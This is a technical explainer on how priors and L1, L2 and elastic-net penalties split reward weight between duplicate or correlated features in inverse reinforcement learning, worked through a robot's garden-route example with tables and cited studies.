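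Predictive accuracy may not be enough to choose a scaling. On one of Larsson and Wallin's three real datasets, ridge regression reached a low validation error with every scaling they tried, but on the other two its error depended on the scaling. When scaling has little effect on predictions, a designer has to use knowledge of the features to decide what counts as an equal amount of each.

### The general rule for a Gaussian prior

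A change of units and a change of prior width are both special cases of one formula. Let the prior have mean θ₀ and covariance matrix S, and suppose that the data depend on the weights only through a single weighted sum a·θ. For the robot, a lists how much the shortcut adds to each count, so a = (1, 1) in equal units. Because the likelihood depends only on a·θ, its gradient is some number g times a. Setting the slope of the log posterior to zero gives θ̂ = θ₀ + gSa. If the estimated sum is s, multiplying both sides by a determines g, and the result is

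θ̂ = θ₀ + Sa (s − a·θ₀) / (aᵀSa).

The factor s − a·θ₀ is the gap between the sum the data support and the sum expected under the prior. The vector Sa lists each weight's prior covariance with the sum. The update therefore starts each weight at its prior mean and adds a share of the gap proportional to that covariance.

If the weights are independent under the prior, with standard deviations of 2 for grass and 1 for flower beds, then Sa is (4, 1) and aᵀSa is 5. Grass gets −1.6, four fifths of the total of −2, and flower beds get −0.4. Each share is proportional to the prior variance, so a weight whose prior is twice as wide gets four times the credit. The table adds correlation between the weights and keeps the prior mean at zero throughout.

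| Prior standard deviations (grass, flower bed) | Prior correlation | Grass weight | Flower-bed weight | Chance of the path beside the flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | any above −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 27% |
| 2, 1 | 0 | −1.60 | −0.40 | 40% |
| 2, 1 | 0.5 | −1.43 | −0.57 | 36% |
| 2, 1 | −0.8 | −2.67 | 0.67 | 66% |

The last row describes a designer who believes that people who strongly dislike grass tend to like flower beds. On 88 of 100 trips, the demonstrator avoided every flower bed that came with grass, yet the estimated flower-bed weight is positive. When the two prior standard deviations are equal, the correlation doesn't affect how weight is split between the two features.

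The rule also covers features that are mirror images. Suppose the designer replaces "near flower bed" with "on pavement", which is 1 on the paved route and 0 on the shortcut. Then a = (1, −1), and a symmetric prior gives −1 for grass and +1 for pavement. A reader might conclude that the demonstrator both dislikes grass and enjoys pavement, when the trips show only a preference for pavement over grass. Goodman points out that, with two possible outcomes and a Gaussian prior, a modeller can code a feature once or as a mirrored pair and get exactly the same results by adjusting the variance. Here, the mirrored pair's two weights of size 1 would become a single weight of −2.

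### Priors centred on other tasks

Setting the prior mean to zero means assuming that the demonstrator is probably indifferent to every feature. Designers who have already fitted rewards for similar tasks can centre the prior on those weights instead. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) does the same for linear and logistic regression, replacing the zero in the ridge penalty with a target taken from prior knowledge and interpreting the penalty as a normal prior.

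When the prior treats the weights of two identical features as independent with equal variances, the general rule splits the gap between the predicted and observed combined weight equally, so the difference between the two weights stays the same as in the prior mean. Suppose that in other gardens, where grass and flower beds occur separately, the average weights were −2.5 for grass and −0.1 for flower beds. The prior then predicts a combined weight of −2.6. The new demonstrator's trips support −2, so each weight rises by 0.3, to −2.2 for grass and 0.2 for flower beds. The positive weight makes this person seem to like flower beds, but the trips show only that the person is slightly more willing than average to take the shortcut.

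Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built such a prior into maximum-entropy IRL. Their method learns the weights θᵢ for several tasks at once and pulls each set toward the current average θ̄ of all of them. The gradient for task i is

F(τᵢ) − F(π) − λ(θᵢ − θ̄),

where F(τᵢ) is the demonstrated feature counts and F(π) is the counts the model expects. They tested the method in a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, with three reward functions that differed only in the value of gold and silver. Two of the tasks had 1,000 demonstrations each and the third had between 1 and 100. Their method recovered a near-optimal policy for the third task from two demonstrations in all five runs, while ordinary IRL on that task alone needed at least 50 even in its best run.

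The strength of the pull mattered when demonstrations were few. They tried values between 0.01 and 1, and the middle one, 0.1, gave the highest average performance and the least variation between runs. They suspect that the strongest setting made the result too sensitive to the demonstrations from the other tasks. The experiment is evidence that sharing information between tasks reduces the number of demonstrations needed. It did not test how the method divides credit between named features, because it measured behaviour and the program learned a separate reward for each cell without knowing the terrain types.

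Along a flat direction, the first two terms of the gradient cancel, leaving only the pull toward the average. If grass and flower beds are inseparable in one garden but separable in others, the difference between their weights in that garden settles at the average difference in the other gardens. The split is then based on evidence, though from other tasks and perhaps other people. If the two features are inseparable in every garden, the pull only makes the difference the same across gardens, and the average difference stays at its initial value.

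### Copies of a feature

Designers often include several features for one concern, such as "near flower bed", "on the garden border" and "within a metre of plants". If k features have identical counts and the same zero-mean Gaussian prior, each gets a weight of s/k, where s is their combined weight. The squared weights add up to k(s/k)² = s²/k, so the penalty on the group is 1/k of the penalty on a single feature with weight s. The group therefore behaves like one feature whose prior variance is k times as large. The table shows the effect for the robot's 100 trips when each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.5.

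| Identical features | Weight of each | Combined weight | Shortcuts expected in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.51 | −1.51 | 18.1 |
| 2 | −0.85 | −1.70 | 15.4 |
| 5 | −0.37 | −1.86 | 13.5 |
| 10 | −0.19 | −1.92 | 12.8 |

Adding copies of a feature shrinks each copy's weight but increases their combined influence. With ten copies, a designer who ranks features by the size of their weights would put every copy below an unrelated feature with a weight of −0.5, although together the copies count almost four times as much.

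Under an L2 penalty, identical predictors get more total weight than one of them would get alone. Breheny's notes give an example with two observations and two identical predictors. With no L1 term and an L2 strength of 1, each coefficient is 1/3, so they add up to 2/3. With only one of the predictors in the model, the same penalty gives a coefficient of 1/2. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* states that each of k identical predictors gets one kth of the coefficient that a single one would get alone, and Hastie likewise writes that the copies' coefficients add up to the single coefficient. This common simplification is exact only as the penalty approaches zero.

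Duplicate features also shift credit between different concerns. Suppose the designer includes one grass feature and three flower-bed features, all with identical counts on the available routes. Each gets a weight of −0.5, so the flower-bed features total −1.5. The two extra copies reduce the chance of taking a paved path beside a flower bed from 27% to 18%. Giving each flower-bed feature a third of the usual prior variance restores an even division, with −1 for grass and −1 for flower beds in total. But the designer has to decide which features express the same concern, and can't tell from the counts because they are the same for grass and flower beds.

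## How L1 penalties and Laplace priors choose among duplicates

Under an L2 penalty every copy of a feature keeps some weight, so a designer who lists many overlapping features gets many small weights. An L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, sets many weights to exactly zero. Designers use it to shorten the list, as Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) did when they learned cost functions for robot grasping. The usual account, that L1 keeps one of several duplicates and drops the others, is often true of near duplicates but not of exact ones, among which the penalty makes no selection. Zou and Hastie write that with a group of highly correlated predictors L1 "tends to select only one variable from the group", no matter which. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* likewise describes an arbitrary selection among correlated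 exposures.

### A whole segment of best weights

*Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* explains that an L2 penalty pushes each coefficient toward zero with a force proportional to its size, while an L1 penalty pushes all nonzero coefficients equally hard. Replacing the weights (−2, 0) with (−1, −1) therefore halves the sum of squares but leaves the sum of absolute values at 2.

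In L1-penalized regression (the lasso), the optimal coefficients of two identical predictors never have opposite signs, and any division of their total between them, from all on one to all on the other, is also optimal (Zou and Hastie, Lemma 2(b)). This is because the fit depends only on the sum of the two coefficients, a and b, and |a| + |b| is never less than |a + b|, with equality exactly when a and b do not have opposite signs. Like Lemma 2(a), this result carries over to maximum-entropy IRL.

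For the robot's 100 trips, take λ = 1, which corresponds to a Laplace prior with scale 1. The condition for the best weights is

observed count − expected count = λ · sign(θⱼ) if θⱼ is not zero,
|observed count − expected count| ≤ λ if θⱼ is zero.

The demonstrator took 12 shortcuts, so the fitted model expects 13, and the combined weight is log(0.13/0.87) = −1.90. Both features have a mismatch of −1, which satisfies the condition for either a negative or a zero weight. Every pair on the segment from (−1.90, 0) to (0, −1.90) is therefore optimal. The pair (−4.90, 3.00) fits the trips equally well, but its absolute weights sum to 7.90, so the penalty excludes it. In Bayesian terms, the posterior density is equally high along the whole segment, so there is no single MAP estimate, although the posterior mean is unique.

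The combined weight also stays at −1.90 whether there is one copy of the feature or ten, whereas under an L2 penalty it grows with every added copy.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that an L1 problem has either one solution or infinitely many. All solutions make the same predictions and have the same total absolute weight, and no feature has a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another. These results extend to logistic regression and other strictly convex losses, and they cover the maximum-entropy likelihood if one measures feature counts relative to a reference route. Tibshirani also proves that the solution is unique with probability one if the features come from a continuous distribution. This guarantee often does not apply in reward learning, where many features are tile counts or yes/no indicators. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for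 the Lasso* (2017) lists discrete predictors and perfect collinearity as situations in which several optimal solutions can exist.

### The solver picks the point

A program still has to return one pair of weights. Many L1 solvers use coordinate descent, which optimizes one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. Starting from zero, such a solver sets the grass weight to −1.90. When it reaches the flower bed's weight, the mismatch is already down to −1, so zero is optimal. If the designer had listed the flower bed first, the flower bed would have received all the weight. Breheny calls this dependence on the order of the features "rather undesirable".

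A gradient method that updates both weights together, by contrast, keeps the difference between them constant as long as they have the same sign, because identical features have identical gradients and the L1 term adds the same amount to both. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal.

| Procedure | Grass weight | Flower-bed weight | Chance of the path beside the flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
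| One weight at a time from zero, grass first | −1.90 | 0 | 50% |
| One weight at a time from zero, flower bed first | 0 | −1.90 | 13% |
| Both together, starting at (0, 0) | −0.95 | −0.95 | 28% |
| Both together, starting at (−0.6, −0.1) | −1.20 | −0.70 | 33% |

The weights in all four rows minimize the same penalized objective for the same trips, so a proof that a solver reaches the minimum doesn't determine which of them it returns. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) gives two algorithms for penalized maximum-entropy models and proves that both reach the best value of the objective. Both start with all weights at zero. In each round, one algorithm changes only the weight expected to improve the objective most, and the other changes all weights at once. On the robot's trips, the one-weight algorithm would put the full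 −1.90 on one feature in its first round and then stop, while the all-at-once algorithm would keep the two weights equal.

Tibshirani found that two algorithms gave different lasso solutions for a regression with five observations and ten predictors, where the fourth predictor was the average of the second and third. One algorithm gave the second, third and fourth predictors coefficients of 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497, and the other gave them 0.869, 0.624 and 0. An analyst would have called the fourth predictor important or irrelevant depending on the algorithm.

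Tibshirani's remedy is to use linear programming to compute the lowest and highest value each coefficient takes among all the optimal solutions. In the example, the fourth coefficient can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.25 and the third from 0 to 0.62, so an optimal solution can omit either of them, but not both. The second coefficient lies between 0.25 and 0.87, so every optimal solution includes the second predictor. Although it is an exact linear combination of the third and fourth, omitting it would raise the total absolute weight. For the robot, both ranges run from −1.90 to 0, and a designer can learn much more from them than from any single row of the table above.

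### Near copies

If grass and flowers sometimes occur separately, the best pair of weights is usually unique, and one of the two is often zero. While both weights are negative, moving weight from one to the other does not change the L1 penalty, so the data alone determine the difference between them. When the features are nearly collinear, the estimate of that difference is very poor. If the estimated difference is larger than the combined weight, one weight reaches zero and normally stays there, because crossing zero would increase the penalty.

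The earlier example with 100 choices and a variance of 0.1 per feature shows how often this happens. If the demonstrator's true weights are −1 and −1 and λ is 1, the L1 estimate of the combined weight is about −1.90. If the log-likelihood is also close to a parabola, the unpenalized estimate of the difference between the two weights has a standard error of √(2/(nv(1 − r))), which is 4.5 at a correlation of 0.99. That estimate falls outside the range from −1.90 to 1.90 about two thirds of the time.

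| Correlation r | Chance that exactly one of two equally important features gets a zero |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 89% |

These percentages are rough because so few trips separate the features, but they explain why people say that L1 picks one feature. Relatedly, Zou and Hastie point out that in regression with two predictors, the gap between the coefficients depends on the angle between the response and the difference of the predictors, and its effect need not vanish as the correlation approaches one.

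So few observations determine the winner that a single one can change it. We can add four choices to the robot's 100 trips. Two are between a paved path and an otherwise equal path over grass without flowers, and two are between a paved path and an otherwise equal path beside flowers without grass. The table gives the best weights with λ = 1 for both penalties.

| Grass path taken (of 2) | Flower path taken (of 2) | L1 weights (grass, flower bed) | L2 weights (grass, flower bed) |
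|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.98, −0.98 | −0.98, −0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.92, 0 | −1.31, −0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, −1.92 | −0.60, −1.31 |

Changing one of the 104 decisions moves the flower bed's L1 weight from −0.98 to exactly zero. The L2 weights also move, but both features keep a substantial weight.

### What a zero means

The optimality condition for a zero weight requires only that the feature's mismatch be no larger than λ once the other features have their weights. Another feature may already account for its effect, so the demonstrator may still care about the feature, even though a designer who sees the zero is likely to conclude otherwise.

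Suppose the demonstrator's true weights are −2 for grass and 0 for flowers, the correlation between the two features is 0.99, and the other settings are as before. Under the same approximation, the estimated weight for flowers is zero in about 51% of data sets, and the estimated weight for grass, the only feature that matters, is zero in about 19%. In the rest, both features get some weight. Dudík and colleagues warn about losing the relevant feature in their own application, predicting where bird species live from climate and terrain. If two environmental variables are identical and only one affects the birds, the method "may easily pick the wrong one", and the model then shows no response to the variable that matters.

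A strong penalty can also set a weight to zero when the data are strong evidence against zero. In the garden with the lawn route, which the demonstrator never took, the trips suggest a liking for flowers. With λ = 1, the L1 weights are −3.77 for grass and +1.70 for flower beds. With λ = 4, they are −2.35 and 0. The second model predicts eight lawn trips in 100, and if it were correct, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.02%.

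### Unequal units and overlapping totals

Under an L1 penalty, a difference in units breaks the tie between otherwise identical features. In the earlier example, where the flower-bed count is ten times the grass count, producing the total of about −2 takes an absolute weight of 2 on grass alone but only 0.2 on the flower bed alone. The L1 solution is therefore (0, −0.2), whichever solver the designer uses. Even if one count is only 1% larger than the other, an L1 penalty gives everything to the feature with the larger count, while an L2 penalty divides the contributions 49.5 to 50.5.

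More generally, let feature j have count aⱼ on the shortcut and its own penalty coefficient λⱼ. Each unit that feature j contributes to the reward then adds λⱼ/|aⱼ| to the penalty. The feature with the smallest ratio receives all the weight, unless another feature has the same ratio.

Features that overlap in other ways follow the same arithmetic. A designer might list the miles on each of four road types and also the total length of the route. Suppose the data support rewards of −1, −2, −3 and −4 per mile on the four types. Each of these is the weight t on total length plus the road type's own weight, so the L1 penalty is proportional to

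|t| + |−1 − t| + |−2 − t| + |−3 − t| + |−4 − t|.

This sum is smallest when t is the median of 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4, which is −2. The fitted weights are −2 for total length and +1, 0, −1 and −2 for the road types. A reader might conclude that the driver enjoys the first type of road and is indifferent to the second, although every mile on either lowers the driver's reward.

### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

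So far λ has been a number that the designer chooses. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive an L1 penalty from the limited accuracy of the demonstrated feature counts. A few demonstrations give only an estimate of the expert's average counts, so they do not ask the model to match them exactly. Their method starts from a baseline policy, which produces trajectories with distribution Q, and finds the distribution P that is closest to Q in relative entropy while keeping each expected count within a threshold εᵢ of the demonstrated average f̂ᵢ:

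minimize Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/Q(τ)), subject to |Σ P(τ)fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i.

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraints:

Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/Q(τ)) − Σ θᵢ(Σ P(τ)fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ) − Σ |θᵢ|εᵢ + η(Σ P(τ) − 1).

The absolute values arise because each threshold imposes two constraints, one on overshooting the demonstrated average and one on undershooting it. The reward weight θᵢ is the difference between the two constraints' non-negative multipliers. The expected count cannot be at both limits at once, so at least one multiplier is zero, and |θᵢ| therefore equals their sum.

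Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), which is the maximum-entropy formula with the baseline as an extra factor. Substituting it back leaves a function of the weights alone, the dual, which the method maximizes:

g(θ) = θ·f̂ − log Z(θ) − Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|.

The first two terms are the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, apart from a constant. The last term is an L1 penalty with a separate coefficient for each feature. For m demonstrations, a threshold of εᵢ on the average count corresponds to λᵢ = mεᵢ in the earlier notation.

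Boularias and colleagues set the thresholds with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true mean:

εᵢ = √(−log(1 − δ)/(2n)) · (1 − γᴴ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) · (max fᵢ − min fᵢ).

Here n is the number of trajectories, δ is a confidence level, γ is the discount factor and H is the length of a trajectory. For the robot's single choice, with n = 100, δ = 0.95 and a baseline that takes each route half the time, the threshold is 0.12, a strong penalty equivalent to λ = 12.2. It shrinks the combined weight to −1.14 and raises the expected number of shortcuts from 12 to 24 in 100.

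The last factor in the threshold is the feature's range, and it removes the effect of units on the penalty. If the flower-bed count is c times the grass count, its range is c times as large, so ε_bed = c·ε_grass. The penalty is then

ε_grass|θ_grass| + c·ε_grass|θ_bed| = ε_grass(|θ_grass| + |cθ_bed|).

The bracketed terms are the absolute contributions of the two features on the shortcut. Their sum is the same for every split in which the contributions don't have opposite signs, so rescaled copies tie, just as copies in equal units do.

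The solver can still make the split depend on the features' units. Boularias and colleagues maximize the dual by subgradient ascent, which updates all the weights at once. If c is 10, the mismatch and the threshold are both ten times as large for the flower bed as for grass, so each step in its weight is also ten times as large. When both weights start at zero, the flower bed therefore ends up with ten times the weight of grass. Its feature values are also ten times as large, so it gets about 99% of the contribution, even though the objective is the same however the two split the credit.

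The 290 features in their test on the ball-in-a-cup game contain a less obvious redundancy. They include the absolute positions of the ball and the cup, and also their relative position, which is the difference between the two. A weight w on relative position has the same effect as w on the ball's position and −w on the cup's. The range of a difference is never more than the sum of the two ranges, so the penalty on the relative feature is never larger than the penalty on that pair, and is usually smaller.

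### Other ways to relax the match

The link between thresholds and the L1 penalty is one case of a duality that Dudík and colleagues prove for maximum-entropy models in general. They minimize relative entropy plus any closed convex cost U(u) on the mismatches u between the model's expected feature values and the observed averages. The corresponding weights maximize the average log-likelihood minus a penalty, and for costs that treat positive and negative mismatches alike, the penalty is

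penalty(θ) = max over u of [θ·u − U(u)],

known as the convex conjugate of U. With a threshold β, the largest value of θu for u between −β and β is β|θ|, which gives the L1 penalty. If the cost is instead u²/(2α), then θu − u²/(2α) is largest at u = αθ, where it equals αθ²/2, an L2 penalty. The equation u = αθ is the earlier rule that each L2 weight is proportional to its feature's leftover mismatch.

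| Cost of a mismatch | Penalty on the weight | Prior | Best division between exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatch allowed | None | Flat | Any |
| Free up to β, forbidden beyond | L1 | Laplace | Any without opposite signs |
| Grows with the square of the mismatch | L2 | Gaussian | Equal |
| Free up to β, then grows with the square of the excess | L1 plus L2 | Compromise between Laplace and Gaussian | Equal |

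This also explains why duplicating a feature has different effects under L1 and L2 penalties. With L1, the duplicate only repeats an existing threshold on the mismatch in feature counts, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged and the split of weight between the copies undetermined. With L2, the duplicate doubles the squared penalty on the mismatch, so the model matches that count more closely and the combined weight grows.

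In their experiments, Dudík and colleagues made each threshold proportional to the feature's standard deviation instead of its range. This is equivalent to standardizing the features first, and it also stops the penalty from favoring one rescaled copy over another.

### The elastic net

The last row of the table is the elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed partly because the lasso divides weight so arbitrarily among correlated predictors. Its penalty is

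λ₁Σ|θⱼ| + (λ₂/2)Σθⱼ².

The L1 term is constant along the segment of L1 solutions, so the squared term alone determines how the weight is divided. Exact copies in the same units therefore get equal weights for any positive λ₂. Tibshirani proves for regression that, as λ₂ approaches zero, the elastic net solution approaches the L1 solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, except for a negligible set of responses. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.001, the robot's two weights are −0.95 each, and their sum is still −1.90.

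A larger λ₂ also holds near copies together, but it shrinks the combined weight a second time. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the robot's combined weight is −1.82, compared with −1.90 under either penalty alone and −1.99 without a penalty. The loss can be much greater when data are scarce. In Breheny's example with two identical predictors, least squares puts the total coefficient at 1. For λ₁ below 1, the elastic net gives each predictor

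(1 − λ₁)/(2 + λ₂).

With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 1, each weight is 0.3, for a total of 0.6. The L1 penalty alone would give a total of 0.9.

Zou and Hastie call this version "naïve" and correct it by multiplying every coefficient by 1 + λ₂. For uncorrelated, standardized predictors, this factor exactly cancels the shrinkage from the L2 term. For two identical predictors, the L2 term divides the total of their coefficients by only 1 + λ₂/2, so the correction is too large. In Breheny's example, it raises the total from 0.6 to 1.2, above the least-squares value of 1. The elastic net thus determines how the total is split between identical predictors, which the data cannot do, but it somewhat distorts the total itself.

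The equal division assumes that correlated features have similar effects. Breheny simulated regressions with 50 observations and 100 features, five of which had effects of equal size. At high correlations, the elastic net was more accurate than the lasso, and its advantage was much greater when those five were correlated only with one another than when all 100 were correlated with one another. When correlations were near zero, the lasso was often more accurate. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* points out that the elastic net groups exposures because they occur together, which is not evidence that they have similar effects.

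The elastic net's split also depends on the features' units. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, it gives grass a weight of exactly zero once the flower-bed count is more than about twice the grass count.

In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) apply an elastic net to each update of their robot-learning method's weights, not to the weights themselves. They include the L1 term so that only the most important features change at a time. In their first set of experiments, however, the L1 coefficient is 10⁻⁶ and the L2 coefficient is 10⁻², so the L2 term pushes harder against any weight change larger than 0.0001. The weights of exact copies then change by equal amounts, and since all weights start at 0.01, they remain equal. Because the penalty applies only to the current update, it does not keep pulling the combined weight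 toward zero, and the method largely avoids the double shrinkage.

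## What the full Bayesian posterior says about each weight

A MAP estimate is a single pair of weights, even when many other pairs are just as probable. A full Bayesian analysis gives a posterior density for every pair, from which a designer can calculate, for example, how likely it is that the robot's demonstrator dislikes flower beds at all.

### The posterior along the flat direction

Hold the combined weight at −2 and write the two weights as

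θ_grass = −1 + t and θ_bed = −1 − t.

The weight is all on grass at t = −1, split evenly at t = 0, and all on the flower bed at t = 1. The trips are equally likely at every t, so the posterior density of t is proportional to the prior density of the pair of weights at that t.

For independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, that density is proportional to

exp(−[(−1 + t)² + (−1 − t)²]/2) = exp(−1 − t²).

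This is a bell curve with variance ½, or a standard deviation of 0.71. The grass weight is positive when t is above 1, which has a probability of 8%.

For Laplace priors with scale 1, the density is proportional to

exp(−|−1 + t| − |−1 − t|), which equals exp(−2) if |t| ≤ 1 and exp(−2|t|) otherwise.

The density is flat between the corners at t = −1 and t = 1, where one weight is zero, and falls exponentially beyond them. The flat part has an area of 2e⁻² and each tail has an area of ½e⁻², so both weights are negative with probability 2/3, and each weight is positive with probability 1/6. The standard deviation of t is 1.03.

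Part of the difference arises because a Laplace prior with scale 1 has a standard deviation of 1.41, which makes it wider than the Gaussian. The last row of the table uses a Laplace prior with a standard deviation of 1.

| Prior on each weight | Standard deviation of t | Chance that a given weight is positive | Average chance of the path beside the flower bed | Central 95% range of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
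| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.71 | 8% | 29% | 8% to 60% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1.03 | 17% | 30% | 5% to 72% |
| Laplace, scale 0.71 | 0.87 | 13% | 30% | 7% to 64% |

The averages are close to the 27% that an even split predicts, but the ranges are wide because the trips provide little information about this new choice.

The two priors differ more when the combined weight is large. If it were −10, the standard deviation of t under the Gaussian prior would still be 0.71. The chance that one feature carries at least 90% of the total would be about one in 65 million, compared with 27% under the Laplace prior with scale 1. A designer who chooses the Gaussian prior only to keep weights small is therefore also assuming, with near certainty, that strong preferences are spread over both features.

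*Scalable Bayesian shrinkage and uncertainty quantification in high-dimensional regression* describes a construction that explains the difference. Drawing a weight from a Laplace prior is equivalent to drawing a variance from an exponential distribution and then drawing the weight from a Gaussian with that variance. Under a Gaussian prior, each feature's share of the combined weight is proportional to its prior variance. If the two variances are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, the grass variance is equally likely to be any fraction of their total. The trips don't change this, because the prior for the combined weight depends only on the total variance. Laplace priors therefore leave the ratio of the two variances uncertain, whereas equal Gaussian priors fix it at one.

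### When the mean and the MAP estimate disagree

Swapping the two features changes neither the likelihood nor the prior, so the posterior mean is the even split under both priors. With a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate is also the even split. With a Laplace prior, every point on the L1 segment is a MAP estimate, including (−2, 0), which suggests indifference to flower beds. Under the Laplace posterior, however, the flower-bed weight has a mean of −1 and an 83% chance of being negative. It has zero probability of being exactly 0, because the posterior is continuous.

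Park and Casella (2008), in *The Bayesian Lasso*, note that a full Bayesian analysis would normally report the posterior mean or median, neither of which selects variables as the lasso does. Hans (2009), in *Bayesian lasso regression*, also emphasizes the posterior mean, because it makes new observations easier to predict.

*Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) shows that when only a few of many coefficients are nonzero, the full Laplace posterior approaches the truth more slowly than its mode, and calls the full posterior "useless for uncertainty quantification". *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regerssion* (2023) extends the warning to predictions. A designer with hundreds of mostly irrelevant features could therefore get a good L1 estimate but poor error bars from the same prior.

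In IRL, Choi and Kim argue for the MAP estimate because the posterior mean averages over rewards that are inconsistent with the behaviour. Their example is a chain of five states that gives a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns to the left end. The optimal policy always tries to move right. They estimated the two end rewards from optimal behaviour, restricting each to between 0 and 1. Even with Gaussian priors centred on the true values, the posterior mean implied the wrong action at the left end, while the MAP estimate implied the correct action in every state. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean implied the wrong action in two states.

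The grid experiments are less one-sided. They compared the two estimates in four settings, using a uniform prior and the same form of likelihood. The posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four, but the MAP estimate gave better behaviour in three. With 36 features, for example, the error in the weights was 3.27 for the mean and 4.45 for the MAP estimate, while the loss in value was 1.38 for the mean and 0.13 for the MAP estimate. Someone who wants to interpret the weights and someone who wants to imitate the expert could reasonably choose different estimates.

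Averaging weights along a direction where the likelihood is exactly flat doesn't worsen the fit, because every point along it fits the demonstrations equally well. The posterior mean can still be a set of weights that a person is unlikely to have, as happens with priors that favour exact zeros.

### Why separate error bars mislead

The combined weight is not known exactly. With 100 trips and the Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1, its posterior standard deviation is about 0.3. Each weight is half the combined weight plus or minus t, and t is independent of the combined weight under this prior, so

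variance of each weight = 0.3²/4 + 0.5 ≈ 0.52,
covariance of the two weights = 0.3²/4 − 0.5 ≈ −0.48.

The weights for grass and flower beds have a posterior correlation of −0.92. Each weight's separate 95% interval is about −2.4 to 0.4, which includes zero, so a designer might remove both features. But the interval for the combined weight is about −2.5 to −1.4, which is strong evidence that the demonstrator dislikes at least one of them.

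If the designer instead keeps both features and combines their error bars as if they were independent, the interval for the combined weight would run from about −3.9 to 0.1, and the predicted chance of the shortcut would range from 2% to 52%. Under the joint posterior, that chance ranges from 7% to 20%.

More trips through the same garden make the separate intervals even less informative about the sum. After 10,000 trips, the combined weight has a standard deviation of only 0.03, but each separate weight still has a standard deviation of 0.71. The correlation between the two weights is −0.999.

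### Priors that allow exact zeros

A designer who suspects that many listed features are irrelevant can use a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each weight a probability 1 − q of being exactly zero (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a broad distribution (the slab). The posterior then gives each feature an inclusion probability, the probability that its weight is not zero. *Model uncertainty and variable selection in Bayesian lasso regression* (Hans, 2010) describes how to calculate inclusion probabilities for regressions with Laplace priors.

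The robot's trips rule out two zero weights. The remaining cases are grass alone and flower bed alone, each with prior probability q(1 − q), and both features together, with prior probability q². If all three fit equally well, then

P(grass included) = [q(1 − q) + q²] / [2q(1 − q) + q²] = 1/(2 − q).

This probability is 67% at q = 0.5 and 53% at q = 0.1. Someone who sees 53% for grass and 53% for flower beds might think the trips are almost uninformative, even though at least one of the two certainly matters.

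With k copies, each has an inclusion probability of q/(1 − (1 − q)ᵏ), which is only 15% for ten copies and q = 0.1. A popular rule, the median probability model, keeps features whose inclusion probability is at least one half, so it would drop all ten. In *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018) prove for regression that, with exact copies and a suitable slab, the best single model for prediction depends on the probability that at least one copy belongs in the model.

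Ghosh and Ghattas (2015), in *Bayesian Variable Selection Under Collinearity*, found in real and simulated data that separate and joint summaries can conflict about the importance of strongly correlated covariates. They recommend also checking the correlation matrix and calculating joint inclusion probabilities, and they warn that the posterior over models can have several peaks. For example, at q = 0.1, the robot's posterior gives 47% to grass alone, 47% to the flower bed alone and 5% to both together. The posterior mean splits the weight evenly, as if the demonstrator disliked both features equally, even though the probability that the demonstrator dislikes both is only 5%.

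*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reviews measures of "jointness", which compare the odds of including one variable when another is in the model with the odds when it is not. For the robot, grass is certain to be included if the flower bed is out of the model, but its probability of inclusion is only the prior value q if the flower bed is in. Economists call this pattern disjointness, and one cause listed in the review is high collinearity between variables that substitute for each other.

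#### The width of the slab

The formula 1/(2 − q) assumes that one copy fits as well as two. Barbieri and colleagues show that this holds for a g-prior, a Gaussian slab with a covariance based on that of the features. This prior gives the total effect of the copies the same prior variance however many the model includes. With independent slabs, each added copy widens the prior on the combined weight, as it does under an L2 penalty, which changes how probable a total of −2 is. The table shows the results for the robot at q = 0.5.

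| Slab | Chance that both weights are nonzero | Inclusion probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| g-prior | 33% | 67% |
| Independent, standard deviation 1 | 49% | 75% |
| Independent, standard deviation 3 | 28% | 64% |

With the narrow slab, a single weight of −2 is fairly improbable, so the posterior favours sharing the total between the two features. With the wide slab, the second feature adds variance that isn't needed to reach a total of −2. The trips are the same in every row, so the probability that the demonstrator cares about both features comes from the designer's choice of slab.

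Having k copies of a feature also raises the prior probability that the group matters from q to 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. At q = 0.5, ten copies of a flower-bed feature have a 99.9% prior chance of including at least one nonzero weight. Barbieri and colleagues discuss lowering each copy's prior probability to 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k), here 6.7%, which restores the group's intended 50% chance. But if the data show that the group is needed, each copy's inclusion probability is still only 13%, so the median probability model drops them all. Barbieri and colleagues also note that the right correction is much less clear for features that are correlated but not identical.

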